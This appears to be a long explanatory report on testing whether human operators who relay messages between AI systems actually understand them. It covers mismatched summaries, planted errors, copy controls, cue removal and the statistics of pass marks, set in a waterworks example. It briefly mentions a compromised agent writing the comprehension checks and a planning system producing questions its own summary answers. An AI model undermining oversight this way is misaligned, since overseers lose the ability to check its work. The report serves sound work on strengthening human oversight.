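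In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can. They argue that developers should design AI agents around what people need to oversee them, for example by slowing them down at important decisions. The results on silent defects support the objection, though short programming tasks can't establish how trained overseers would perform in other fields.

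Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed it in July 2026 along with the other requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.

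Annex III lists AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, so Article 14 might eventually cover a system like the one that controls the pumps, depending on its intended purpose. According to the amending law's introduction, AI meant only for efficiency or automation does not count as having a safety function.

Article 14 requires the company that supplies the system to make it possible for overseers to understand it, "as appropriate and proportionate", but doesn't require anyone to test whether they do. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but doesn't specify how to establish that they have them. An organisation could check using planted errors or questions, though the law doesn't require either.

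Technical standards could be more specific. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the need to define when oversight is effective. By October 2026, however, only one of the standards the Commission requested for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerned quality management.

The Act's rule on AI literacy already applies, but the 2026 law weakened it. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they have to "take measures to support" its development. An employer can apparently comply by offering a course, without checking whether anyone who took it can tell a sound AI message from a faulty one.

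## Which test protocols carry over to a person between two AI systems?

An employer could adapt six test protocols to check whether a person understands the messages they pass between two AI systems. The protocols come from research on horses, facilitators and programmers, and from routine practice in airports and hospitals. No published study seems to have used any of them to measure comprehension in a person in this role, so they are proposals for that purpose.

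| Protocol | What the tester changes | A relay who understands | A relay who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched trial | The message and its AI-written summary disagree | Describes the message, or reports the conflict | Repeats the summary |
| New questions | The relay has no AI tools | Works out answers that the message doesn't state | Recites phrases or guesses |
| Planted error | Some messages contain a known fault | Stops the message and names the fault | Passes it on, or objects without a reason |
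| Meaningless message | Some messages make no sense | Stops the message or asks about it | Passes it on |
| Copy control | Automatic forwarding takes the person's place | Changes the outcome when messages are faulty | Changes nothing, or makes things worse |
| Cue removal | One cue disappears at a time | Scores about the same | Does worse without the cue they relied on |

How well a protocol suits a person relaying messages depends on her job. An approver should stop faulty requests, so passing one on counts against her. Someone told to forward everything is doing her job when she forwards nonsense, so a tester can learn what she understood only by asking her.

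### A summary that contradicts the request

A tester at the waterworks could run a mismatched trial with two texts on one screen, much as Wheeler and colleagues did with two pictures.

Suppose the control system starts the pumps whenever the tank is below its minimum level, and the planning system's request reads, "Lower the tank's minimum level from 40% to 25% during maintenance." The tester puts "Tank minimum lowered to 20% until midnight" in the box above the request, where the operator normally sees an AI-written summary. The operator knows that the control system will receive the request and not the summary. She decides whether to approve the request, and the tester then asks her what the pumps will do in four situations if it goes through.

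| Situation | Answer from the request | Answer from the summary | Answer from the usual 40% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pm, work under way, tank at 23% | Start | Stay off | Start |
| 1 am, work still under way, tank at 35% | Stay off | Start | Start |
| 10 pm, work under way, tank at 15% | Start | Start | Start |
| 10 pm, work under way, tank at 38% | Stay off | Stay off | Start |

The tester should record which column the operator's answers match, because the number of right answers can't distinguish an operator who read only the summary from one who read nothing and assumed the usual limit. Both get two of the four right. The answers can also show that an operator combined the summary with the request. Someone who took "20%" from the summary and "during maintenance" from the request would say that the pumps start only when the tank is at 15%.

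An operator who read both texts carefully should say that the texts disagree, ideally before she approves anything. The tester should still ask the four questions, because the operator could notice that two numbers differ without knowing what either one does. For the same reason, some of the false summaries should give the right figure but the wrong duration.

The test may change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. After two or three false summaries, the operator may read every request closely until the testing stops, so most of the summaries should be accurate. The materials take little work to prepare, since someone only has to write the false summaries and check that each one leads to a different answer than the request itself. But a false summary could mislead an operator who is doing real work, so this test should be run in a rehearsal.

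### New questions with no AI to help

A mismatched summary and new questions make up for each other's weaknesses. An operator given a false summary but asked only what the request said could repeat "25% during maintenance" without knowing what a minimum is. If the summary were accurate, she could answer questions about the four situations without reading the request. When the summary differs from the request and the questions require inference, she can keep getting all four right only by reading the request and working out what it means.

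Repeating an instruction is easier than applying it. HealthDay's *Prescription Labels Often Misunderstood by Patients* describes a study in which Terry Davis and colleagues showed prescription labels to 395 adults. Among those with low literacy, 70.7% could correctly state the instruction "take two tablets by mouth twice daily", but only 34.7% could show how many pills that meant in a day. A tester who only asked them to state the instruction would have concluded that about twice as many understood it.

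For the waterworks test, the operator leaves her phone behind and goes to a room without a computer. Following Pfungst's rule for blind trials, someone who doesn't know the answers reads the questions from a card and writes down what the operator says. She answers half of the questions before she gets a printed copy of the request and half after. If she does badly from memory but well with the copy, she can understand the request, though she may have forgotten the details or may not have read it properly before. If she does badly even with the copy, she probably can't understand it.

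In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested people on AI-written work in a similar way. They had 54 computer science students build a browser game using either an AI agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Afterwards, without having been warned, the students answered up to 12 questions about their own code while seeing only a few snippets of it. The students with the agent had produced more accurate programs but scored much lower on the questions.

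Questions can give away their own answers, so Balepur and colleagues gave 12 of the pilot questions to two students who had not seen the code. The students got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. A waterworks tester could try the questions on an operator who has never seen the request. If that operator does well, the questions are testing general knowledge of pumps.

The students with the agent did worse on three of the four kinds of question, but not clearly worse when asked how the website would change if part of the code changed. That kind is the most similar to asking what the pumps will do at 1 am. A tester should therefore not rely on inference questions alone, but use several kinds, including what a phrase in the request is for and what the request leaves open, such as who tells the control system that maintenance is over.

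### Should the questioner be an expert?

A questioner who doesn't know the answers can't leak them, but also can't follow up on a vague reply. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, prefer expert questioners. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for AI research that an AI system may have largely written. These people may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors depart from their prepared questions whenever an answer sounds rehearsed. If the responsible people can't explain the work, any release that depends on it has to wait.

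These audits are also a proposal. They would be better than a fixed list at exposing someone who had crammed, but an expert who nods at the right moment could help an operator much as von Osten helped Hans. At the waterworks, an uninformed questioner could ask the fixed questions first and an engineer could then follow up, with separate scores for the two parts.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey in which about 60% of code reviewers said they ask for things such as a human explanation, a statement of which parts AI wrote, or a named owner before reviewing an AI-generated change. One reviewer still helps newcomers but first asks them "to show they understand the change". A written explanation is weak evidence of understanding, though, because a newcomer can get one from a chatbot too.

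Companies that sell AI systems seem to pay less attention to whether the person understands the messages. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) looks at products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce in which an AI agent hands a conversation over to a human employee. The employee gets the history or a summary, but the products' documentation doesn't describe any check that they have understood it. The paper suggests having the person explain the material, apply it and say what remains unresolved before taking over.

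### What teach-back can and can't show

Hospitals check patients' understanding with a method called teach-back, in which a nurse or doctor explains something and then asks the patient to say it in their own words. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality advises staff not to ask "Do you understand?", because patients tend to say yes even when they don't. Patients may look at a handout but should not read from it, and a patient who repeats the explanation word for word may not have understood it. The agency also recommends asking patients to show how they will take their medicines.

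*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) compared two groups of patients at an emergency department in the Netherlands: 239 who received the usual discharge explanation and 244 who also had a teach-back conversation with a nurse. Immediately afterwards, 49.0% of the first group and 11.9% of the second had gaps in their understanding. After two to four days, the figures were 53.1% and 34.1%. The usual explanation took about three minutes, and teach-back added 1 minute 39 seconds on average.

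The immediate improvement probably overstates how much more the patients understood. The nurse had just gone through the same four topics the researcher then asked about and had corrected any mistakes, so the patients had rehearsed. The researchers also did not assign patients to the groups at random and knew which group each patient was in. Later evidence is mixed. According to *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, a recent meta-analysis of studies in adults found no consistent effect on knowledge, and the definition of teach-back varies between studies.

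Teach-back would be a good habit for a relay but a weak test of understanding. The waterworks could have the operator explain each unusual request to a colleague before she approves it. This would take a minute or two and may catch a misunderstanding in time. But the colleague knows the request and helps her until she gets it right, so a correct explanation at the end doesn't show what she understood at the start. A tester would have to record her first attempt and then ask her about something the colleague had not covered.

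### Planted errors and fictional bombs

Planted errors can test several kinds of knowledge. To find out whether the operator reads whole requests, the tester could add a contradiction: "Lower the tank's minimum level from 40% to 25% during maintenance. Keep the tank above 30% at all times." A second request could give the current minimum as 45% when it is 40%, an error she can catch only if she knows the setting. A third could lower the minimum to 5%, which is a mistake if the pumps need more water than that to run safely. An operator who catches the contradiction but misses the 5% understands the text but doesn't know enough about the tank.

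The operator should get credit for stopping a faulty request only if she says what is wrong with it. The tester also has to include sound requests, because an operator who rejects everything will stop every faulty one. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains how research on baggage screening deals with the same problem by counting four outcomes. For an operator passing messages between AI systems, these would be faulty requests stopped, faulty requests passed, sound requests stopped and sound requests passed.

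Airports have long used planted errors to test screeners. Their software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of real passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise almost never learn whether they could recognise one. The software gives them feedback and records the proportion of planted threats they detect. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

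Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied the test images at one European airport, where screeners detected 88% of the planted threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 images, which deliberately included extra missed threats. After correcting for this, they calculated that 34% of the airport's test images looked unrealistic. In some, a threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Images looked unrealistic far more often when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than inside a bag (8%).

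Riz à Porta and colleagues think the detection rate for planted threats probably overstates how well screeners would detect real ones. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who detect more planted threats also do better in a separate certification test.

A planted fault in a water request can be just as artificial. If the real planning system never contradicts itself, an operator could learn that a contradiction means a test, and catch every one without getting better at noticing real mistakes. The best source of faults is the system's own past errors. Threats looked more natural in cluttered bags, and a wrong figure may be less conspicuous in a request full of valve numbers and times. The planted requests also have to arrive at ordinary hours and load at the usual speed. None of the nine screeners interviewed had noticed a delay or a noise that gave the test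 images away, but a waterworks' home-made testing software might produce one.

Missing an error doesn't prove that the operator understood nothing, as was also true of the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted. Catching an error and explaining it is better evidence, provided that no AI checker pointed it out. This protocol is also among the more laborious ones, since an expert has to write believable faults and somebody has to keep them from reaching the real pumps.

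At least one pilot study combines planted errors with approval of an AI agent's actions. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON, compares an ordinary confirmation button with two alternatives among high school computer science students. The students either have to predict what the agent's action will do before approving it, or answer questions the agent writes to check their understanding. The planted faults include misleading summaries and hidden changes to settings, and the study also counts how often students object to requests with no planted fault. This design is very close to what a test of relays needs, but the published abstract gives no results, and the students approve actions instead of passing messages to a second AI system.

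### Messages that make no sense

A meaningless message is the easiest test to prepare. The tester could shuffle the words of the request, replace it with random characters, or write a fluent sentence with an impossible instruction, such as "Lower the tank's minimum level from 40% to Tuesday during maintenance." An operator who glances at the screen will probably notice the shuffled words, but she has to read the sentence to notice "Tuesday".

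Failing this test reveals more than passing it. An approver who lets through a tank level of "Tuesday" almost certainly wasn't reading closely. One who stops it shows only that she knows a tank level can't be a weekday, which simple software could also check. Balepur and colleagues similarly used attention checks to exclude five of their 59 original participants, but measured comprehension with separate questions.

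The random characters need more care, because an operator may have a good reason to forward them. AI systems and other software often exchange codes that people can't read, and she may assume that this is one of them. Before the test, the waterworks has to tell operators what to do with unreadable text. Forwarding the characters shows very little about an operator who was given no rule, but if she was told to stop anything she can't explain, it shows that she ignored the rule.

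### Automatic forwarding in the person's place

In a copy control, the tester sends some requests through the operator and others straight to the receiving system, then compares what the receiving system does. Edelson and colleagues used a similar control in facilitated communication when they replaced the facilitator with a mechanical arm support.

The copy control needs planted errors to be worth running, because the comparison reveals little when every request is sound. If 100 sound requests arrive, an operator who understands them and one who never reads them both approve all 100, and software forwards all 100. The control system does the same thing in each case. If ten of the requests are faulty, the software and the careless operator still forward everything, while the careful operator might stop seven. The control system then behaves differently in those seven cases, and the tester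 can see what the careful operator added.

A difference doesn't always count in the operator's favour. If she summarises requests and leaves out how long the change should last, the control system will behave worse than it would with automatic forwarding. The tester has to judge whether each difference was an improvement. AI systems may also respond differently to the same text on two occasions. Forwarding each request automatically twice would show how much the responses vary without a person involved.

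*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published experiment on an AI-human-AI channel. Each contributor in a chain worked on a short story and passed the result to the next. The stages were a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. AI did every task in some chains, while people took over one kind of task in others. For example, a human reviewer read an AI-written draft and wrote feedback for the AI that would revise it.

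Human reviewers made no detectable difference to how varied the stories were. The final stories in their chains scored 0.21 on the measure of variety, compared with averages of 0.19 for all-AI chains and 0.53 for all-human chains. The effect was much larger when people wrote the plan and AI did all the later work, with final stories scoring 0.36.

This result doesn't show that the reviewers failed to understand the stories. Li and colleagues did not ask them any comprehension questions, and found that revisers mostly took little of the advice. A reviewer could have understood a draft perfectly and still had no effect because the next model ignored the feedback. The study also compared the person with an AI reviewer, whereas a copy control would compare the person with plain forwarding.

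A copy control at the waterworks has the same weakness. If the operator adds a warning to the request and the control system ignores it, the outcome will be the same as if the request had been forwarded automatically. The tester should therefore record both what the operator sent and what the control system did. The comparison is easy to run with a simulator of the control system, but may be impossible to run safely without one.

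### Taking away one cue at a time

A tester can remove cues to look for the one an operator relies on, much as Pfungst did with the blinders. Suppose the operator's screen shows five cues besides the request: the summary, the "routine" label, a highlighted "approve" button, a red border around unusual figures and the control system's reply. The tester removes one cue at a time and checks which removals make the operator's answers worse.

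One cue can replace another. If the operator normally follows the highlighted button, she may switch to the "routine" label when the highlighting is removed, and her score won't change. The tester would then wrongly conclude that she didn't rely on the highlighting. To prevent this, some trials should start with no cues and add back a single one. With five cues, this takes 12 versions of the screen (one with every cue, five with one cue missing, one with no cues and five with only one cue), compared with 32 for testing every combination.

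In one of her experiments on facilitated typing, listed in *Controlled Studies*, Emiko Kezuka had seven people without disabilities try to find the right answer while a rod connected them to the facilitator. They were more accurate when they couldn't see, so they didn't need visual cues. When a ribbon replaced the rod, the results indicated that they did need the facilitator's pressure. Blocking their sight alone would not have shown where the information was coming from.

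Some things on a screen help people understand. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) found that people who saw an AI agent's work laid out as a workflow answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57% for those who saw it as a chat. If a tester removed such a layout and scores fell, that would not show that the operators had only been following a cue. To check, the tester can make a cue misleading instead of removing it, for example by putting the red border that usually marks an unusual figure around an ordinary one. An operator who needed the border only to find the unusual figure will notice the change, while one who treats it as an instruction to object will object to the ordinary figure.

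Scores should be based on accuracy, because confidence and speed may change for reasons other than understanding. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### What the older tests took for granted

Wheeler's screen worked because the facilitator could learn what the picture was only by seeing it. A screen can't stop an operator from consulting an AI system through her phone, another browser tab or the assistant in her email. The tester needs a device with no network connection and a record of exactly what it displayed, since some software produces a new summary every time someone opens a message.

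The older tests also used a sender that stayed the same, such as a picture of a cup whose name the person typed. But if the operator asks the planning system what "during maintenance" means, it may explain, rewrite the request or add that the change is routine. Two operators taking supposedly the same test could then see different material. To compare them fairly, the tester should save the request beforehand and disconnect the planning system.

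That makes the test less like the job, where asking for clarification is often sensible. A second round could let the operator consult the planning system before the tester takes it away and asks new questions. If she then does well, the explanation taught her something. The planning system must not write those questions, because it could easily produce ones that its own summary answers, even without any intention to mislead. Sabri's pilot examines the more worrying case where someone has compromised the agent that writes the checks.

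Pfungst could reach a verdict on Hans in about six weeks because neither the horse nor the questions changed much. A relay's situation keeps changing. An operator who passes in March may have a new summary tool by June, or a planning system whose typical mistakes have changed. Zhu and colleagues recommend tying such checks to a particular version of the system and repeating them when people leave or assumptions change. Airports go further and test screeners continually as they work. For the waterworks, a few questions every month and after each major update would be more useful than one long examination.

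### Consent, secrecy and live systems

Operators can know that some requests contain planted errors without knowing which ones. Airport screeners work this way, and it seems the fairest arrangement for relays. A secret programme might show ordinary behaviour more accurately for a while, but the first operator to discover it would tell the others, and they would have good reason to feel deceived.

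Short notice is useful for the question sessions, and Bodkin and colleagues want it to be too short for people to learn the material beforehand. They also want auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and language difficulties, and to limit a session to perhaps ninety minutes. A session about one water request should take closer to ten minutes.

Freely given consent is harder to get at work than in a study. Balepur and colleagues let students earn the same course credit with a different assignment instead of taking part, but an operator can't easily refuse her employer. She should at least know beforehand what the tests involve, who will see her results and what could follow from them. Bodkin and colleagues rule out discipline and bad performance reviews for people who fail, even though the failure holds up their work. Airports are stricter with individual screeners. A reasonable compromise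 for the waterworks would be to retrain an operator who repeatedly misses dangerous faults and have someone else approve those requests in the meantime, without cutting her pay.

Medical staff often introduce teach-back as a check on how well they explained something, and *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* suggests that introducing it this way may reduce stigma. An employer could similarly say that the test checks whether the planning system writes clear requests, but this would be dishonest if the employer also planned to use the scores to decide who keeps their job.

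Planted errors must never reach the real pumps. A fictional bomb is safe because it exists only in the X-ray image, but approving a fictional request to drain a tank would normally drain it. The test software should therefore send every planted request to a simulator, whichever button the operator presses. The real control system should also have a fixed lower limit that no message can change, in case the test software fails. Someone on duty has to know which requests are fake, so that they can stop an engineer in time if the operator phones one to close a valve.

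The operator should learn that a request was a test as soon as she has dealt with it. Otherwise she may go on worrying about a fault that doesn't exist or, worse, adjust something by hand to correct it. She may also dismiss a real fault as another test, so the rule has to be that she treats every suspicious request as real, and nobody should criticise her for raising an alarm about a planted one.

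The scorer should be blind too, as in a double-blind test of facilitated communication. In the mismatched trial, the scorer could get her four answers and the two texts, labelled only A and B, and decide which text the answers fit.

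## How many trials are needed, and what does a score show?

Luck affects every score, so an operator who understands nothing may score well by guessing, and one who understands the requests may score badly by chance. More trials make both less likely, and a tester can use probability theory to work out how many are enough.

### Guessing on twenty questions

Suppose the waterworks tester asks 20 questions about the planning system's requests, each with four possible answers, and sets a pass mark of 10. The chance level, the score expected from guessing alone, is 5. A guesser who reaches 10 by luck gets a false pass. Someone who understands the requests but scores below 10 gets a false fail.

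The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k right answers out of n:

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here p is the chance of getting any one question right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. A guesser's probability of getting exactly 10 right is 184,756 × 0.25¹⁰ × 0.75¹⁰, or 0.0099. Adding the probabilities for 11 through 20 brings the total to 0.0139, so a guesser passes about 1.4% of the time.

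Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, examine the same problem in hearing tests where patients pick the word they heard from a short list. They criticise the common practice of treating 25% as a fixed line between guessing and hearing. But their own cut-off is flawed because it uses the probability of one exact score instead of that score or better. On 100 two-option questions, their rule would count 55 right answers as better than guessing, although guessers get 55 or more about 18% of the time. The tester should add up the probabilities of every score from the pass mark upwards.

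The table applies the formula to several tests with four-option questions.

| Questions | Pass mark | Guesser passes | Someone right 50% of the time passes | Someone right 70% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1.6% | 19% | 53% |
| 10 | 6 | 2.0% | 38% | 85% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.4% | 59% | 98% |
| 20 | 12 | 0.1% | 25% | 89% |
| 20 | 14 | 0.003% | 6% | 61% |

Five questions are enough to keep guessers out, but they also fail almost half of the people who are usually right. A test's power is its chance of detecting something that is really there, and *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* (Parsons, Teare and Sitch, 2018) gives 80% or 90% as the usual target. Ten questions give 85% power for the person who is right 70% of the time, and twenty give 98%.

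Someone who is right half the time has a roughly even chance of passing the 20-question test. With the pass mark raised to 14, someone who is right 70% of the time has a roughly even chance instead. Wherever the mark is, people whose ability is near it will pass or fail largely by luck.

On four-option questions, an operator who guesses whenever she doesn't know the answer needs to know only a third of the answers to average 50%. Guessing is easier with two options. On 20 questions about whether the pumps start or stay off, someone who guesses every answer averages 50% and reaches a pass mark of 10 in 59% of attempts. Raising the pass mark to 15 reduces that to 2%.

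A waterworks might reasonably demand more than 70% where mistakes are dangerous. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a detector that is supposed to work 95% of the time and must succeed in at least 17 of 20 trials to pass. A detector that meets the 95% standard has only a 1.6% chance of failing the test. But one that works 80% of the time still has a 41% chance of passing, and one that works 90% of the time has an 87% chance. Twenty trials can therefore distinguish a competent operator from someone who is guessing, but they can't reliably show whether an operator is good or excellent.

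### Reporting a range

A confidence interval is more informative than "pass" because it gives a range of true success rates that fit the score reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

The usual textbook formula works badly for short tests. If the operator gets all 20 questions right, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as though 20 answers had proved that she never makes mistakes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found this problem in a 20-question test of AI models. In their simulations, even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives in this form:

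(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p̂ is the share of right answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. An operator who gets 10 out of 20 right has an interval from 30% to 70%, so she could be barely better than a guesser or the kind of person the test was designed for. A score of 14 gives 48% to 85%, and a perfect 20 gives 84% to 100%.

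Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 97 questions, according to a formula in Lu's guide. Halving that margin takes four times as many.

These calculations assume that each answer is independent of the others, which isn't true if the tester asks four questions about each of five requests. An operator who misreads "during maintenance" may get several of the four wrong for the same reason. Parsons and colleagues give a correction called the design effect:

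1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of questions per request. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the answers about one request are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers about different requests, and 1 if they are always all correct or all incorrect. With four questions per request and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 20 questions carry about as much information as eight independent ones. The interval for a score of 50% then widens to roughly 22% to 78%. This is an approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues found that simple corrections for grouped questions also failed in small tests. The easiest remedy is to use more requests and ask fewer questions about each.

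### Retakes

Letting people retake a test raises its false-pass rate. A guesser who takes the 20-question test seven times, with new questions each time, has a 9% chance of passing at least once. Someone who is right half the time has a 93% chance of passing within three attempts.

Doctors face a similar problem when they look for hidden awareness in unresponsive patients. They ask the patient to imagine moving a hand, then use software to look for a response in the brainwaves. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such methods on recordings made without any study command, so every positive result was false. Three of the methods gave positive results for 14% to 23% of patients. For one of these, the share rose from 14.1% after one run to 62.9% after seven.

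Another of the three had treated measurements taken during the same command as independent. When the researchers corrected this, its false positives in a new group of patients fell from 22.9% to 0.8%. A test's real error rate can therefore be higher than the rate calculated from its formula. The waterworks can find its own test's real false-pass rate by giving the test to people who have never seen the requests, with the same retakes and scoring.

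### How many planted errors?

Three planted errors are enough to raise suspicion about an operator who misses them all. Someone who normally catches 75% of errors would miss three in a row only 1.6% of the time (0.25³). But someone who catches 39%, the overall rate in the experiment with silent defects in AI-written code, would miss five in a row more often than that, about 8% of the time (0.61⁵).

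Catching all three errors shows less. The person with the 39% catch rate catches all three 6% of the time, and the one with the 75% rate only 42% of the time. To tell these two people apart, the tester needs to include more errors in the test and set a pass mark between their usual scores.

| Planted errors | Must catch | Someone who catches 75% passes | Someone who catches 39% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
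| 5 | 3 | 90% | 30% |
| 10 | 6 | 92% | 15% |
| 20 | 12 | 96% | 5% |

Twenty planted errors make a good test, but if one request in ten contains an error, the operator must handle 200 requests. The errors should also be similar in difficulty, because success rates in the code experiment varied widely between defects. An operator who happened to get the easy errors would look much better than a colleague who got the hard ones.

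### What a run of zeros proves

In Wheeler and colleagues' study of facilitated communication, judges found no clear correct response in 180 trials. This result limits how high the true success rate could plausibly be, though it doesn't prove the rate is zero. If each trial had a chance p of success, the probability of 180 failures would be (1 − p)¹⁸⁰. This equals 5% when p is 1.65%, so 1.65% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate.

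Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer, 1.67%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication use this "rule of three" for series of more than 30 cases. Software may give a slightly higher figure, 2.0% for 180 trials. A standard 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so with zero successes its upper limit is a 97.5% bound, as GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains.

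All of these figures assume 180 independent trials, but the trials came from 12 people, and someone who can't spell will fail every time. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* shows how much this can matter with an example of two rats, each measured ten times to test whether they come from a population with an average of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027, which looks like overwhelming evidence that they don't, but treating the rats as the two independent units gives 0.287, which is hardly any evidence.

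For estimating what share of people could pass messages this way, the sample is 12 people, none of whom succeeded. The upper bound on that share is 22%, because if 22% of such people could do it, a random group of 12 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The researchers chose the 12 residents who seemed best at facilitated typing, so the share among other users is probably lower. The mismatched trials are stronger evidence than this count suggests, because they showed where the words came from.

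Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using a cautious upper bound as a best estimate in later calculations can lead to bad decisions. They recommend including what people already know in the estimate. They also point out that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give different estimates. After 180 failures, one common choice gives an average estimate of 0.55% and another gives 0.28%.

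By the same arithmetic, an operator who misses none of 20 planted errors could still miss up to 14% of similar errors.

### What a pass means in different workforces

The 1.4% false-pass rate is the share of guessers who pass. The waterworks probably wants to know what share of the people who passed were guessing. That depends on how many guessers took the test, and you can calculate it with Bayes' rule.

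Suppose 90% of a company's relays guess and the other 10% answer 70% of questions correctly. The share of guessers among those who pass the 20-question test is

(0.9 × 0.014) / (0.9 × 0.014 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.11

About one pass in nine is therefore false. If only 10% of the relays guess, about one pass in 600 is false. But a fail is less reliable in the second company, where about 13% of the people who fail belong to the better group, compared with 0.2% in the first.

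Nobody knows what share of operators don't understand the messages they pass on, but test results can help estimate it. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, propose testing each person separately and working back from the share who pass. On a test with five planted errors, 90% of the better operators pass and 30% of the weaker ones do. If 60% of a large workforce passes, about half the workforce belongs to the better group. Real workforces also include people in between, so this estimate is rough.

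A good test can look unreliable when most of the people taking it are guessing. Testers often check reliability by seeing whether people who do well on one half of the questions also do well on the other, but guessers' scores on the two halves are unrelated. In simulations, *Progressing, not regressing* found low reliability when 75% or 90% of the people tested lacked the knowledge, especially with few trials, even though the test was the same.

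A fail is hard to interpret if nobody knows how often people who understand the material fail the test. *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* calls a failed brainwave test a "null" result instead of a negative one, because even healthy, aware people sometimes fail. The waterworks should try its test on the engineers who wrote the pump rules before relying on it. If several of them fail, the problem is more likely to be the test than their understanding.

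### Open answers

Open questions make guessing much harder. If the tester asks "What will the pumps do at 1 am, and why?", the operator has no list to choose from, and a lucky guess is unlikely to include the right reason. The test may therefore need fewer questions to keep guessers from passing.

But someone has to decide which answers count, and a scorer who likes the operator may give her credit for vague replies such as "it depends on the level". If one in four vague replies gets credit, the chance level is back to 25%. The scorer should therefore not know who gave each answer or whether that person had seen the request. Mixing in answers from people who never saw the request would show how often the scorer gives credit for guesses.

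Employers may want to use an AI model as the scorer. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running statistical tests directly on such scores, because AI judges have biases, including a preference for long or confident answers. This could favour an operator who has learned to sound like the planning system. The problem remains even when the AI judge agrees closely with human scorers. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends having people score some of the answers and using those scores to correct for the AI judge's bias. The accompanying software does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 items or fewer than 15 human scores.

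### Other subjects, other days

An operator who scores 14 out of 20 may have got all ten questions about tank levels right and only four of ten about chlorine dosing. The Wilson intervals are 72% to 100% for tank levels and 17% to 69% for chlorine. On the combined score, she would be allowed to approve chlorine requests she may not understand. Each subject therefore needs enough questions of its own, in this case about 20 on chlorine. Bowyer and colleagues similarly recommend analysing different sub-tasks separately.

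Even within one subject, a score can be used to measure accuracy on a fixed set of questions or to estimate accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes this distinction. The waterworks needs the estimate, because the operator will face requests that were not on the test. The tester should therefore draw the questions from the full range of real requests, including routine ones.

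The same reasoning applies to time. Steffens and colleagues assume that neither learning nor fatigue changes a person's chances during the test, which is doubtful over an hour and clearly wrong over a year. The operator may be unusually alert on the day of the test, and attention may fade after a run of sound requests. Answers from one day are also likely to resemble each other more than answers from different days. If the intraclass correlation within a day is only 0.1, Parsons and colleagues' correction makes 20 answers from one day equivalent to about seven from different days, which is another reason to spread the questions over several months.

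The more often an operator is tested, the more likely she is to fail at least once by chance, which matters if every fail has consequences. An operator who is right 70% of the time has only a 1.7% chance of failing one 20-question test, but a 19% chance of failing at least once in a year of monthly tests. The tester should look at several months of results together before deciding that she no longer understands the requests.
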